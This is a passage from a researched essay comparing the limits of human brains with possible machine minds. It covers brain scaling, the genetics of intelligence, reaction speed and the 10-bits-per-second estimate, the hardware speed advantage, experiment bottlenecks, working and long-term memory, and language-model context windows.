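| 2,800 cm³ | The passages through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex reach their greatest total area |
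| about 3,000 cm³ | Information processed per second reaches its maximum |
| about 3,500 cm³ | The parts of the brain outside the cortex reach their greatest volume, and then shrink |
| 8,750 cm³ | The cortex fills the whole brain |
| at least 15,000 cm³ | Heat and energy supply alone set a limit |

The third row comes from a 1995 study by Peter Cochrane and colleagues, who modelled how connections and signal speed affect processing. They found the human brain 20 to 30 per cent below the optimum. On that estimate, a brain built to the same plan could process at most about 25 to 45 per cent more per second, which it would reach at twice the volume. Hofman concludes that the existing plan cannot be gradually improved.

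His conclusion is too strong for the evidence, since the model he cites contains such a path, though a short one. The models also measure volume, connections and signals, not thinking. Nobody knows what a third more processing would do for a mathematician. Hofman's figure of 3,500 cm³ rests on the plausible but untested assumption that a brain loses power once its inner parts start to shrink. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of Fox's article in Scientific American, Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit and expects diminishing returns instead.

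The models are much more convincing as an argument against enlarging the brain than against improving the internal organisation of a brain of the present size. A brain ten times as large as ours would probably not be ten times as good, and could well be worse.

### Why evolution may have stopped short

There is good evidence that evolution closely tuned the brain's existing design. Axons and dendrites make up about 60 per cent of grey matter, which Laughlin and Sejnowski say is the proportion that minimises delays between neighbouring neurons. Separating grey matter from white also reduces delay, according to *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*. Anyone who proposes an improvement therefore has to explain why evolution has not already made it.

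Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg turned this challenge into a test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They accept three kinds of answer:

- **Changed trade-offs.** A feature that once cost too much may now be affordable. Food and birth belong here, because farming and Caesarean sections have lowered both costs.
- **Different values.** Selection rewards offspring rather than thinking, so there is no reason to expect it to have perfected a skill such as proving theorems about prime numbers.
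- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution may have been unable to build the better version. It can't make copper wires, it can't pass through a worse design on the way to a better one, and it may not have had enough time.

If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspicion, because the proposed improvement probably has a hidden cost.

The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth gives Fox a reason to doubt that restrictions on evolution held brains back much. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look very different, yet he finds the same basic arrangement in their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. When separate lineages arrive at the same solution, it usually has little room for improvement. But all these brains are made of neurons, so the similarity shows at most which arrangement is best for neurons. The similarity is also in circuits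 for tasks that animals have faced for hundreds of millions of years. Algebra is at most a few thousand years old, and there has been no comparable selection for the circuits that do it best.

In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that greater mental ability can have hidden drawbacks. Many abilities, they say, work best at a moderate level, and too much is as harmful as too little. Stimulant drugs, for example, tend to help people with poor attention or working memory, but can make people who started out well perform worse. Someone who concentrates completely on one thing misses whatever else is happening. Exceptional memory can also be a burden. A Californian woman known in research as AJ, who can recall almost every day of her life since her early teens, has described the constant stream of memories as exhausting.

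Such cases show that more of one ability can harm the whole, but they are weak evidence that people in general are already at the best level. AJ's difficulty is that she can't stop the memories from coming, which is a fault in control rather than an excess of storage. A larger store of memories needn't be harder to use if retrieval works well. Higher intelligence within the ordinary range also shows little sign of drawbacks. A 2011 review by Catherine Calvin and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on tests in youth had about a 24 per cent lower risk of dying during the study periods. Some of that advantage surely comes from better jobs and healthier surroundings, and higher intelligence may have had drawbacks in the past that are hard to see in modern conditions.

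### What human differences show

Brain size explains little of the difference in ability between people. In 2019, Gideon Nave and colleagues compared brain size with test scores in more than 13,000 British volunteers and found a correlation of about 0.19, so brain size accounted for less than 4 per cent of the variation in scores. How the brain is organised may matter more. Fox describes a study of 29 people in which those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory, and another in which shorter paths between areas went with higher IQ. The study of 29 people was small, and both it and the other report only correlations, but they fit the view that some brains use the same materials better than others.

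This variation shows that the average person is below the limit of what brains can do, but the ablest people could already have reached it. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that even they are far below it, based on how people inherit intelligence.

Thousands of genetic variants, places where people's DNA differs, each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Suppose that there are 10,000 of them, that the favourable version of each is as common as the unfavourable one, and that all have equal effects that simply add up. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so a person's total is like the number of heads in 20,000 tosses of a coin. The average is 10,000 favourable copies, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 71. With N variants, the distance from the average to a person with every favourable copy, in standard deviations, is

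$$\frac{2N - N}{\sqrt{2N \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}}} = \sqrt{2N} \approx 141$$

The luckiest of the eight billion people alive would be only about 6 standard deviations above average, with around 10,450 favourable copies, leaving more than 9,500 unfavourable ones that could be improved. Nobody has ever come close to the maximum, because inheriting every favourable copy by chance would be like tossing 20,000 heads in a row.

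The number depends heavily on the assumptions. If the favourable version of each variant already had a frequency of 90 per cent, the distance would shrink from 141 standard deviations to 47. That is still enormous, and Hsu can cite farm animals as evidence that selection can go far beyond the original range. At eight weeks, a commercial chicken breed from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a breed from 1957 raised on the same feed.

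### Why 141 standard deviations is not an IQ

Hsu's 141 standard deviations measure only the genetic part of intelligence. If genes account for half of the variation, the 141 correspond to 100 standard deviations of IQ. IQ tests set the average at 100 and count 15 points for each standard deviation, so this would be an IQ of 1,600, compared with about 2,200 if all 141 were counted as standard deviations of IQ. There are also better reasons to reject both figures.

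Genetic effects that add up among living people may not keep adding up so far outside their range. Researchers estimate each variant's effect from people who carry an ordinary mixture of the others. Two variants might speed up the same process, and if either one is enough to bring it to its maximum speed, having both adds nothing. Such overlaps may be too small to notice among people with 10,000 favourable copies but could outweigh everything else among people with 20,000. The limits on axons would also apply, since no combination of existing variants is likely to stop heat from affecting ion channels.

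Trade-offs would also appear. Modern chickens grow so fast that their legs and hearts often fail. In humans, some variants linked with higher cognitive scores are also linked with autism, and a variant that does no harm alongside average genes could do harm among thousands that act in the same direction. The Bostrom and Sandberg test is to ask why the favourable variants have not already spread to everyone. It may be because each copy adds at most a fifth of an IQ point in Hsu's example, too little for selection to act on quickly, or because some variants have harmful effects elsewhere. Each explanation is probably true of some variants.

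Finally, the IQ scale ends at about 195. A score measures how a person ranks among others of the same age, and nobody ranks higher than that, so a score of 1,600 doesn't correspond to any performance that anyone could test.

The argument still matters even if only a small part of the 141 standard deviations is real. If effects kept adding up for just 10 standard deviations before trade-offs took over, the result would be a person far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, with ordinary neurons and genetic variants that people already carry. Hsu has not shown that this would happen, but for the most intelligent people to be at the limit of what brains can do, trade-offs would have to take over almost exactly at the top of the existing human range.

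### What DNA can predict so far

Researchers can test part of the argument by combining a person's known genetic variants into a polygenic score and checking how well it predicts ability. Florence Oxley, Kirsty Wilding and Sophie von Stumm combined the available studies in 2024 and found that these scores had an average correlation of about 0.25 with intelligence in people of European ancestry, which means they explained about 6 per cent of the variation.

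Such figures can be misleading, because parents pass on surroundings as well as genes. Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, since chance largely determines which of their parents' variants each one gets. In a 2022 study of three million people by Aysu Okbay and colleagues, a genetic score explained 12 to 16 per cent of the variation in years of schooling. When they controlled for the parents' scores, the association was about half as strong. The share of variation explained is proportional to the square of the association's strength, so the direct effect explains only about 3 or 4 per cent.

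In 2025 Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, reported a genetic score that predicts general cognitive ability much better than earlier ones. It claimed a correlation of about 0.4, or 16 per cent of the variation, after correcting for the unreliability of the tests, and that most of the predictive power remained when siblings were compared. The company profits from a high figure, so independent replication matters more than usual. Even if the claim is right, a couple who picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect a gain of only 6 or 7 IQ points over a random choice.

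These results support Hsu's premise that very many small effects add up within the normal range. They can't show what happens outside that range, because everyone in the studies falls within it.

### Which limits bind only neurons

A machine doesn't have to pass through a birth canal, fit inside a skull or run on food. It also avoids the physical limits of axons, which carry signals at a few metres per second and can't be thinner than a tenth of a micrometre. Its designers can replace a part outright, whereas evolution has to modify existing parts, and the animal has to survive every step.

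Like the brain, any mind made of many connected parts has to devote space to connections, and signals take longer to cross it as it grows. Chips are worse off than brains in one respect, because they have only a few flat layers for their wires. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that wiring can take up 90 per cent of a chip's volume, compared with 40 to 60 per cent of the brain's. Small parts are noisy in any material. Fox notes that once a transistor's features shrink below about 10 nanometres, a single stray boron atom can make it unpredictable. That size is still about a tenth of the width at which an axon fails.

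Some of the trade-offs that Hills and Hertwig describe would also apply to a machine, and others would not. Any mind with finite resources has to choose what to attend to, because effort spent on one problem is not available for another. But a machine does not have to relive a memory to store it, and its designers can add storage without making it more distractible. Most of the evidence for a nearby ceiling therefore concerns the biological limits of cells and skulls, and the remaining constraints would limit a machine only once it was far larger and faster than a brain.

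## Speed of thought and reaction

Speed is the easiest of a machine's possible advantages to measure, because psychologists have timed human reactions since the nineteenth century. People can return a tennis serve that reaches them in half a second, yet when they speak or type, they convey information thousands of times more slowly than an old telephone modem.

### From stimulus to movement

Suppose someone has to press a key as soon as an arrow appears on a screen. Light-sensitive cells in the eye turn the image into electrical signals, which travel to the primary visual cortex at the back of the head. According to *The role of differential delays in integrating transient visual and proprioceptive information*, this takes at least 40 milliseconds, mainly because the light-sensitive cells are slow. After about 120 milliseconds, activity has spread to most areas of the cortex and the person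 consciously sees the arrow. Once the brain has chosen a movement, the motor cortex sends a command down the spinal cord. *Convergent Associative Motor Cortical Plasticity* reports that a command takes at most about 25 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to a thumb muscle.

*Stimulus-dependent deliberation process leading to a specific motor action* reports the timing of both the visual response and the keypress in the same volunteers. Combined with the other two sources, its results give this sequence:

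| Stage | Time since the arrow appeared |
|---|---|
| Signals reach the primary visual cortex | at least 40 ms |
| The response of the visual cortex peaks | about 110 ms |
| Most areas of the cortex are active | about 120 ms |
| The motor cortex has sent its command | by about 240 ms (calculated) |
| The finger presses the key | about 265 ms |

Subtracting the visual stage and the signal's final journey to the muscle leaves about 130 milliseconds for choosing, preparing and making the finger movement. In practice, the stages overlap. The areas that prepare movements receive information while visual areas are still processing it, and muscles can become active before the brain has made a final decision (Bompas, Sumner and Hedge, *Non-Decision Time*, 2024).

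*Done in 65 ms* (Cecala, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a much faster "express" response, in which a person's arm muscles start to contract less than 100 milliseconds after a target appears. That leaves little time for the cortex to contribute, so the signal probably takes a shortcut through the midbrain and brainstem. For ordinary reactions, faster muscles would help little. *The Speed of Neural Visual Motion Perception and Processing* attributes the reaction times of young elite table tennis players mainly to how quickly their brains process what they see.

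### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that the throughput of human behaviour (the information taken in or produced per unit of time) is about 10 bits per second, almost regardless of the task. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives, and ten bits are enough to choose among about a thousand such alternatives.

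Their first example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's throughput is therefore

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

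Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key do not count, because they don't change the text. Expert typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

The fingers might seem to be the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister reply with the sport of solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, in which competitors first study the cube and then solve it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds studying it. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits, and Cherry took these in at 11.8 bits per second before he had turned a single face. Other activities give similar rates:

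| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | about 7 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The figure of ten bits per second is evidently an order of magnitude rather than a constant. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* puts mouse users at about 5 to 6 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Zheng says she did not believe the first few estimates until she found the same small number in almost every behaviour.

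The senses take in far more information than people use. Each of the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, or 1.6 billion in total, so a typist uses roughly one bit in every hundred million that arrive. Zheng and Meister cannot explain why people use so little. They doubt that the brain is short of neurons, since a fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000, and the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 flies. Yet people pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have an enormous advantage.

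Human thought may be slow because it inherited its structure from the first nervous systems. These steered an animal towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. If so, the slow rate reflects how evolution arranged the neurons, and another arrangement of the same cells might be faster. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get round the limit. Until someone identifies the cause, we cannot say whether 10 bits per second is near the limit for all brains or specific to human ones.

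### What the estimate leaves out

In 2025, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". Sauerbrei had already told the New York Times (reprinted by New Savanna, 2024) that the estimate of 10 bits per second omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

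Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, has estimated the missing part. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions, and we record them 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. This is an upper bound, and probably far too high, because it treats every combination of positions as equally likely, even though a knee that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. Zheng and Meister avoided this mistake in their estimate for a typist by not treating every key as equally probable.

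The estimated information rate also depends on the level of description. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on animal communication, cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words. The higher figure includes detail that listeners could largely predict from the words.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure and explains why it is so low. A person solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next, while trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest. But the estimates all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so it is still unknown whether the brain forms plans at a faster rate.

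Throughput is also a poor measure of how much thinking someone does. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but she has not thought any less than a typist. The limit of 10 bits per second applies to how quickly people can take in a situation and respond to it, which matters much more in traffic than in philosophy.

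### The factor of 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares offer an estimate of how much faster a machine could think. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online supplement to their book, they compare the switches in a computer chip with the electrical pulses, or spikes, that neurons send. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and they put the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second. They then suppose that imitating one spike takes a thousand switches in a row, each depending on the one before:

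$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{switches per second}}{10^{3}\ \text{switches per spike} \times 10^{2}\ \text{spikes per second}} = 10^{4}$$

They consider the allowance of a thousand very generous. The figure of a hundred spikes a second is less generous, because some neurons briefly fire several hundred times a second, which would reduce the factor to a few thousand. Modern chips switch several billion times a second, which roughly offsets that reduction.

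The calculation covers only one component, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. It accounts for the effects of a spike but not for the processing that determines whether a neuron sends one. They would be surprised if that processing needed well over a thousand steps in a row, but they know of no scientific consensus on the question. The calculation also leaves out the time signals take to cross the machine.

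To gain the full speedup, a machine would need separate circuits for all of the brain's neurons. At a hundred spikes a second, a reaction that takes a quarter of a second has room for only about 25 spikes in succession, and the brain gets so much done in so few steps because billions of neurons work at once. With 300 transistors for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, the machine would need about 26 trillion transistors, roughly as many as a hundred leading AI chips contain, not counting any for the connections between neurons. Designers could use fewer circuits and have each imitate many neurons in turn, but the machine would then be slower.

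A speed advantage depends above all on knowing what the circuits should compute. Yudkowsky and Soares write that computers outpace people once people work out how to make them do the right sort of calculation. Pocket calculators show how large the advantage is for arithmetic, where people have known the right method for centuries. Ten thousand times human speed is a reasonable estimate of what the hardware permits, though not a prediction of any actual system's speed. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the hardware would still allow a mind a hundred times as fast as ours.

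### How fast machines are now

Language models write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Commercial models in 2026 typically produce about 50 to a few hundred tokens a second. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model it released in February 2026, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes nearly 40 times as fast as the typist, and at 1,000 it writes nearly 400 times as fast. If each word carries 5 bits, as it does for the typist, these rates come to about 375 and 3,750 bits per second.

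Language models are still well short of being 10,000 times faster than humans, because the hardware has to run through the network again for every token, and fetching the network's stored numbers from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Writing speed also overstates their speed of thought, because many models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer and can spend minutes on a question that an expert would answer at once.

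Finished work is a better test but harder to compare. OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Mukunda, a critic of forecasts of rapid progress, notes that mathematicians had been trying and failing to solve the problem since the 1930s. Even if the solution is right, dividing ninety years by 88 hours does not give a ratio of speeds, because no mathematician worked on the problem continuously for that long, and a computer system can run many copies of a model at once.

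Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison of reactions. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that Swift, an autonomous drone, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. By 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology had also beaten champion pilots in a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi. Swift's delay between sensing and acting was about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. It could respond in the time an image takes to get from a human eye to the visual cortex. Although Swift reacted more than five times as fast, its best time was only about half a second, or 3 per cent, better than the best human time in a race of 17 or 18 seconds, because motors and air resistance limit every drone's speed.

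In other contests, machines react so fast that organisers have to limit their speed. Zheng and Meister note that programs may play against people in tournaments of the strategy game StarCraft only if they act no faster than a human can. Such limits help to show whether a machine wins by making better decisions or only by making them faster. Researchers have likewise slowed an AI to human pace in an experiment on persuasion.

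### Waiting for the rest of the world

A one-day experiment would feel like 27 years to a mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as ours. If someone took five seconds to answer its question, the wait would feel like 14 hours. The faster a mind is, the more of its time it spends waiting for things that do not speed up with it.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the general rule in 1967. If a share *p* of a job can run *s* times as fast, and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

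$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

A biology project might take 1,000 days, with 900 spent thinking and writing and 100 spent waiting for cells to grow. Scientists who think ten times as fast would finish in 190 days, which speeds up the project about fivefold. If they thought 10,000 times as fast, they would finish in just over 100 days, a speedup of almost tenfold. Faster thinking can't speed up the project more than tenfold because the cells still need 100 days to grow, and the first tenfold increase in thinking speed achieves more than half of that maximum.

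Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that much of the world's important work has this structure. One of his examples is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the Los Alamos laboratory, where the physicists designed the weapons, accounted for 4 per cent of the project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 per cent. Mukunda also argues that curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond, and that greater intelligence may help more of those experiments succeed but cannot remove the wait.

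The Manhattan Project is weaker evidence for his view than the percentages suggest. They are shares of cost, and a cheap stage can still delay everything else. They also do not separate thinking from building, since engineers had to design the plants. The plants were expensive partly because the project pursued plutonium as well as three ways of enriching uranium, when nobody knew which would work in time. Longer or better thought beforehand might have made some of that construction unnecessary.

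The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that a faster mind can use its extra time to choose better experiments, so the part of the job that cannot speed up may shrink. If the biologists needed only a third as many experiments, their 100 days of waiting would fall to about 33, and the gain would rise from tenfold to thirtyfold. They could also run experiments side by side or replace some with calculations. Mukunda's own account of the invention of the aeroplane fits this reply. Samuel Langley had government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but he relied on models whose design did not work at full size, and his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, where each test was quick and cheap.

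Even a well-chosen experiment can take a fixed amount of time. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years will take five years, however well it is designed. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic and one of the optimists Mukunda criticises, predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speedup, the same as in the example where a tenth of the work cannot speed up.

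### How hard things are to build

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, finds it plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they do all AI research, but is less sure what follows for other technologies. Ajeya Cotra, who writes forecasts about AI, expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI replies that the time depends on how hard such things are to make, which hardly anyone has tried to work out. It suggests choosing one technology and estimating how long a specific number of AI workers, with a specific speed and equipment, would need to develop it.

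The theory behind an invention can precede its construction by decades. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, but the first rocket reached space only 41 years later. Engineers spent much of that time working out how to pump the fuel, cool the engine and steer the rocket, and faster minds would have shortened that work.

Factories may not be a fixed delay either. Epoch AI cites Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that could double its capacity in weeks, given plenty of robot labour. The result assumes that the robots already exist, and Epoch AI could think of no other public analysis of this kind. Neither side can yet say how long the physical work would take. The case for a very large gain from speed is strongest in mathematics and software, where a computer can carry out and check most of the work,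 and weaker in medicine and heavy industry, at least until machines can build and run the laboratories and factories.

### Whether speed can replace quality

In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. This seems unlikely, because a dog cannot write down a thought and return to it. People can, so a sped-up human mind would be much more likely to reach new insights. With enough time it could learn every branch of mathematics, check each guess, and invent methods that made the difficult steps routine.

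When there is a deadline, an observer who sees only the results may be unable to tell whether a mind did well by thinking fast or by thinking well. A weak chess player with two hours can match a stronger one with five minutes. Extra time does not help every mind equally. In 2024 the research organisation METR gave AI agents and human experts the same AI engineering problems. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and with a total of two hours for each problem, the best agent scored four times as high. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the best agent, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

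Those agents are long out of date, and newer ones can work productively for much longer. But the experiment shows that speed is of limited use without good enough thinking. The agents tried many ideas early and then gained little from further time, so running them ten times as fast would only have brought them to the same plateau sooner.

A fast mind therefore differs in kind from a better one only if it stops making progress before it can do what the better one can. A human-level mind that could keep improving its methods might make progress for a very long time and, as Bostrom expects, eventually build a better mind. At 10,000 times human speed, it would have 10,000 years of thought in one calendar year, nearly as long as people have farmed. But over that period the human population grew to billions, and people could test their ideas as they went.

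## Memory, copying and shared learning

Human working memory is very small, and thinking faster does not help someone who loses track of a problem halfway through. Long-term memory is much larger and can last for life, but it is hard to pass on, and an expert's knowledge is lost when she dies unless she has taught it to someone. A mind in software might avoid both limits.

### How much people can hold at once

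In 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised evidence that people can remember about seven items for a short time. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later experiments and put the limit at three to five "chunks". A chunk is whatever a person already treats as one thing. Someone who knows the abbreviation BBC, for example, can hold its letters as one chunk instead of three. According to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, the main theories all allow for long-term memory to help in this way, and also to interfere. Psychologists still dispute the exact number, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares Cowan's model with a rival that allows seven units.

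The limit on working memory may apply more to the links between items, which reasoning depends on, than to the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the list and very rarely one that had not been on it. They remembered which words they had seen but lost track of where each one belonged.

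*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) measured how many related variables people can consider together. Thirty academics and graduate students were given bar graphs of invented data and incomplete sentences describing them. One graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. A harder graph would show that this difference depends on a third variable, such as icing, and so on up to five. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four. With five, the participants did no better than chance, although they were used to reading this kind of data. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?*, a news report on the experiment, quotes comments such as "I kept losing information".

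The researchers chose unfamiliar problems because people normally combine variables into chunks. A baker thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step. The limit of four is therefore a limit on new relationships, and an expert can handle far more in her own field. But difficult research consists largely of new relationships. According to a University of Queensland press release (2005), overloaded workers may fall back on a simplified version of a task, leave something out and make the wrong decision.

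### How much people remember in a lifetime

Estimates of long-term memory differ by a factor of a hundred billion.

| What the estimate counts | Bits |
|---|---|
| What people demonstrably retain over a lifetime | about 10⁹ |
| New connections, if each of 10 billion cortical neurons can make or drop ten | 10¹¹ |
| The strengths of all the brain's synapses | 4 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Every conceivable connection between cortical neurons | 10²⁰ |

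The lowest figure comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), which estimated memory from people's performance on tests. As *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains, Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took sensitive tests, often multiple-choice ones. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, so that good guesses did not count as memories. People retained about two bits per second of study, whatever the material. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day over 70 years comes to about 3 billion bits, or under 400 megabytes.

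The third row counts synapses, the junctions between neurons, whose strengths change as an animal learns. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) examined places in rat brain tissue where one neuron connects twice to the same branch of another. The two synapses have received the same signals, so they should be equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets the strength. Sizes typically varied by about 8 per cent within a pair and by a factor of 60 across all synapses. That leaves room for about 26 distinguishable sizes, and choosing one of 26 takes 4.7 bits. The estimate rests on 20 pairs from three rats. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) applied a different method to the main tissue sample and got between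 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The table multiplies these figures by the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses that Merkle gives for the human brain. The other two rows come from *Cellular computation and cognition*, which treats the brain's wiring as a store, though it acknowledges that most of the 10²⁰ conceivable connections could never form.

The estimates differ so much because Landauer measured how much people can retrieve from memory, while the others measure how much the brain's synapses could hold. Synapses also store how to see, walk and ride a bicycle, none of which Landauer tested. The brain probably stores much of its information in more than one place. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that an ideal observer could read every synapse directly, whereas a network has to retrieve its memories through its own noisy signals. Landauer speculated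 that people can recall facts so flexibly because the brain has far more hardware than the facts require, which would mean that the extra hardware is not free to store more facts.

A fair comparison with a machine should also count what the machine can reproduce. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained language models on random strings, which a model can only memorise, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight (weights are the numbers a network learns in training). Their largest model had about 1.5 billion weights. If the same rate holds at larger sizes, a model with a trillion weights could store about 3.6 trillion bits, over a thousand times Landauer's figure for a person.

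### Context windows

A language model's weights serve as its long-term memory. Its context window is the text it can use while producing the next token, including its instructions, any documents and what it has written so far. Several commercial models in 2026 accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words.

The context window resembles working memory in that a model can use new facts there immediately, without any change to its weights, and loses them when the session ends. Unlike working memory, which fades within seconds, the window keeps every word exactly, like a long sheet of paper that the model can see all at once. Having all the words available doesn't guarantee that the model can relate them all to one another.

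Most language models relate words through a mechanism called attention, in which each layer compares every token with the tokens before it, two at a time. In 2023 Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky proved that a small attention layer can find matching pairs of items, but that a single layer must grow in proportion to the length of the input to find matching triples. Real models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so this does not limit them to pairs. But the result does show that a model can have access to a million words without understanding how they fit together.

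Language models are worse at finding information in a long text when the question shares few words with the relevant sentence. Early tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked models to retrieve it, and models soon did this almost perfectly. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues introduced NoLiMa, a test that removes the shared words that made the search easy. A model might have to work out which character has been to Dresden when the only clue is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in that city. GPT-4o scored 99 per cent on short texts and 70 per cent at 32,000 tokens, the length at which 11 of the 13 models lost more than half of their short-text score.

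Other tests require a model to combine information from the whole text. In Oolong, which Amanda Bertsch and colleagues published in late 2025, a model has to classify hundreds of short entries and answer questions about the totals, such as which category is the most common. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50 per cent at 128,000 tokens. OpenAI's GraphWalks test fills the context with a list of connections between points, and the model has to find the points a given number of steps from a starting point. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 93 per cent on lists of up to 128,000 tokens but only 21 per cent on lists of between 256,000 and a million tokens. OpenAI's models of a year earlier scored about 60 per cent on the shorter lists, so the length of text that models can reason over is growing quickly, though it is still shorter than the length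 they can accept.

### Whether paper and computers already remove the limit

One objection is that people stopped depending on working memory when they learned to write. A scientist can hold only four things in mind, but this hardly matters because she has notebooks, databases and simulations.

Halford's participants could not work out how five variables interacted, even though they had the graphs in front of them the whole time and didn't need to remember the data. External storage keeps facts available but does not let a person relate them all at once.

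Suppose a bakery varies five features of a cake, each with two options, and records the sales of all 32 combinations. The manager wants to know whether the advantage of fresh cakes over frozen ones depends on the other four features acting together. She can work this out on paper by subtracting the frozen sales from the fresh sales in 16 pairs, then subtracting those differences from one another in 8 pairs, then 4, then 2, then 1. These 31 subtractions give her the five-way interaction, and she never has to think about more than two numbers at a time.

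A woman studying a bakery's records can work out on paper that five features interact, because statisticians have already divided the problem into small steps. She learns that the features interact, but not why, and she can picture all five at once no better than before. She also has to know which question to ask. If the bakery recorded 1,000 variables, there would be about 8 trillion sets of five to check. A computer could check many of them, but it would find a huge number of coincidences, and someone would still have to judge which results made sense.

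In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two groups of medical papers that hardly ever cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go cold and numb, have unusually thick blood. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later small trial gave the idea some support. The connection was within human reach, since anyone could follow it once he had made it, but people had missed it until then because no single person knew both findings.

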